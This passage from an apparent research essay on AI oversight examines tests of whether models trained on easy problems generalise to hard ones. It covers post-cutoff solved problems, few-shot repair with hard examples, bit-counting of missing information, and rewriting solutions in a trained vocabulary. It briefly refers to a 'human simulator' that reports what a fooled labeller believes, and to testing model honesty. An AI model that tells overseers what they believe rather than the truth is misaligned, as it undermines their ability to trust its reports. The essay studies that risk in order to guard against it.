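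The result may also depend on how many attempts the model gets at each problem. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) reports that training only on hard problems barely improved single-attempt accuracy, which later fell as the model forgot how to solve easy problems. But with 128 attempts per problem, the model could solve more and more of the problems it had been unable to solve before training. Training on easy problems reduced the number it could solve in 128 attempts. A model trained on easy problems may therefore fail on a hard one because training suppressed a solution it could have found before.

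Equal performance by the two models can also mislead. It may mean that easy problems teach what the hard ones need, or that neither set taught anything and both only drew out what the model already knew. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that the training method doesn't settle which of these happened. Imitating good solutions can give a model behaviour it would not have produced alone, and reinforcement learning may only make existing behaviour more common.

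This test needs the most labels of the five, because it uses hard problems for both training and testing. An overseer can run it on problems a little easier than the real targets, but not on the targets themselves.

### Problems solved after the cutoff

This test uses problems that were open at the model's cutoff, the date its training data ends, and that people or machines have solved since. We train the model on easy problems, then compare its answers to the once-open problems with the solutions. Of the five tests, this one comes closest to real oversight, because nobody had labels for these problems when the training text was written.

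A model may do well on a test because it has already read the answers. Kordi and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule this out for their own questions, and that only test sets collected after every model's training cutoff would do so. Answers can also reach a model indirectly. Woodward and colleagues note that even if their small model had never read a particular textbook, the larger model that wrote its training problems might have. They checked by comparing gains on two published sets of problems with gains on a private set that neither model could have seen. The gains were 5.6 and 5.9 percentage points on the published sets and 5.7 on the private one, so memorised answers were probably not the main cause.

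A success on this test is good evidence that the model had every concept the problem needed. But a solution may use much older ideas, including a decisive lemma that has been in print for decades. The answer must also be hard to guess. Most mathematicians expect the Riemann hypothesis to be true, so a model could give that verdict by repeating the common view. Asking it to tell a correct proof from a subtly broken one would be more informative.

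Failures are harder to interpret, since a model may have run out of time or output length, or made a careless mistake. The choice of problems also biases the test towards success. Problems solved within a year or two of the cutoff were probably closer to existing ideas than those that remain open, so a judge that does well on them may do worse on the open ones.

This test suits software flaws better than research questions. People keep finding new flaws, public records show when each became known, and a working demonstration settles whether the flaw is real. But researchers may not know for years whether an experiment showed that a model was honest, and until they do, there is no label to test the judge against.

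### How few hard examples repair a failure

If a model trained on easy problems fails on hard ones, we can add a few hard ones with trusted labels to its training and see how many it takes to fix the failure. *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning* (Liu, Schwartz and Smith, 2019) introduced this method for small models that decide whether one sentence follows from another. Adding irrelevant words such as "and true is true" to a sentence lowered these models' accuracy. Training one of them on 100 altered examples closed more than 90% of the gap between its accuracy on altered and ordinary sentences. Its original training data had contained nothing like the altered examples. Misspelled words also lowered the models' accuracy, but training on misspelled examples hardly helped, which pointed to a weakness in the models themselves.

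A third result showed that a model can appear repaired without having learned the missing skill. Another set of sentences required arithmetic. After training on 100 examples, the same model did as well on them as it had on ordinary sentences, but it got worse at the ordinary ones. It could hardly have learned arithmetic from so few examples. Liu and colleagues found that three simple rules were enough to score above 80% on the arithmetic sentences. For example, 35% of the examples contained "more than" or "less than" in the second sentence, and 95% of those had the same answer. Scores on this set could therefore hardly distinguish a model using such shortcuts from one doing arithmetic. Testing the retrained model on the original problems, and on hard problems from another source, can help expose these shortcuts.

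When problems differ only in length, a few long training examples help a lot. *Length Generalization in Arithmetic Transformers* (2023) trained models to multiply five-digit numbers by three-digit ones and tested them on 35-digit numbers. Adding 50 long examples to a training set of 5,000 made the models succeed, but fewer than 25 were not enough. *The Imitation Game* (2025) found a similar effect on various reasoning tasks, where a small share of long examples quickly raised performance on long inputs to its maximum.

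But the number of examples needed also depends on the size of the training set and the length of the problem. In the multiplication experiment, it took about 30 long examples when the training set had 1,000 short ones, 70 when it had 10,000, and 100 when it had 100,000. The count also rose in proportion to the length of the test numbers. A higher count therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the problem involves a new concept.

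A few examples can also teach something new. *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) uses an artificial task that requires a series of decisions. Each hard problem contains four difficult decisions, drawn from eight types, and the model initially had no preference for the right choice on any of them. Ordinary reinforcement learning reached 99.1% on easy problems and 0.0% on hard ones. A method that offered the model guided solutions, and kept only those that passed a check, reached 99.5% on hard problems after accepting an average of 7.4 guided solutions per run. So few were enough because the same eight types of decision recurred across problems.

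The checking mattered because the guide was always wrong about three of the eight types. A model that learned directly from the guide, including its errors, reached only 12.8%.

What the test measures is closer to the amount of missing information than to whether a concept is missing. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose measuring that information in bits. They add up, over the training examples,

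(bits for this label before training on it) − (average bits per label for the finished model).

A label takes −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the model assigns to the right answer. If four labels take 3, 2, 1 and 1 bits in turn, and labels on new problems take 0.5 bits each with the finished model, training has added 2.5 + 1.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 5 bits.

Donoway and colleagues also explain why counting examples isn't enough. Suppose a model considers 1,024 rules equally likely, and each rule predicts a different answer to some question. Learning the right answer removes ten bits of uncertainty, while learning a thousand answers on which all the rules agree removes none. The small models that had never seen zero as a number needed dozens of examples to learn it, but the new courier needed only one timed delivery because the theorem already supplied the rest of the rule.

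This test needs labels for only a few hard problems, so it may be affordable. A laboratory might settle ten research questions with long and expensive experiments and use those as the examples. But the labels must come from a source that doesn't share the errors of the people who labelled the easy problems. If someone fooled by a tampered camera labels the hard cases in the vault, the new examples will favour the human simulator.

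### Writing known solutions in the trained vocabulary

The last test examines solutions and requires no training on hard problems. We take a hard problem with a known solution, list the operations, definitions and lemmas used in the training problems, and rewrite the solution using only those. If the rewritten solution just has more of the same steps, the problem is a longer version of the easy ones. If the rewrite is impossible or too long to write out, the solution uses a concept that is absent in one of the first two senses: the items on the list can define it only at impractical length, or not at all.

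The test can't detect the third sense of difficulty, where a concept has a short definition but training never used it. Burnside's lemma is such a concept for a model trained only on sums. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) gives a simpler example. The researchers labelled a poem as better if it mentioned the sun, then asked a model to judge poems without showing it the labels. The rule is short, but the model's concept of a good poem had nothing to do with the sun, and the method failed. Where the model already had the relevant concept, the same method worked without labels. On a task where people were right about 60% of the time, it reached 80%, the same accuracy as training on the correct answers.

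For a large language model, nobody can list the vocabulary, because it includes whatever the model absorbed in earlier training. But we can use the model's own predictions to calculate how many bits each step of a known solution takes. A step with a predicted probability of 1 in 8 takes 3 bits, and one with a probability of 1 in a million takes about 20.

The total number of bits in a solution can overstate how hard the problem is for the model. Fifty steps of 3 bits each add up to 150 bits, so the model will practically never write that exact solution, but it may still solve the problem easily because many other solutions would also work. A single 20-bit step is a more serious obstacle if every solution needs it, because the model would take that step only about once in a million attempts. Unfamiliar notation can also make an ordinary step take many bits, so someone has to read the step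 and check whether rewording it makes it more likely.

Aguilar and colleagues ran a small automatic version of the test. They fitted a rule using as few terms as possible from a given vocabulary, such as powers or sines, and measured its error outside the training range. In four experiments, including one on the orbits of planets around other stars, the right vocabulary left an error of at most 0.012, while wrong ones left errors from about 0.04 to several hundred thousand. When no vocabulary they tried could express the true rule, all of them left some error, and its size didn't show which vocabulary was closest. The measurement also used data from outside the training range, which in oversight would mean trusted labels for hard problems.

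Even a careful rewriting gives only an upper limit on the length a problem needs, because someone may later find a shorter solution.

The test starts from a known solution, so an overseer can apply it only to solved problems that seem similar to the open one. There are many solved problems of this kind for bugs. "The program closes the same file twice" is easy to write in terms of what each line of code does, while the processor leaks of 2018 can't be expressed in those terms. Nobody yet has an accepted solution to rewrite for the question of whether an experiment shows that a model is honest.
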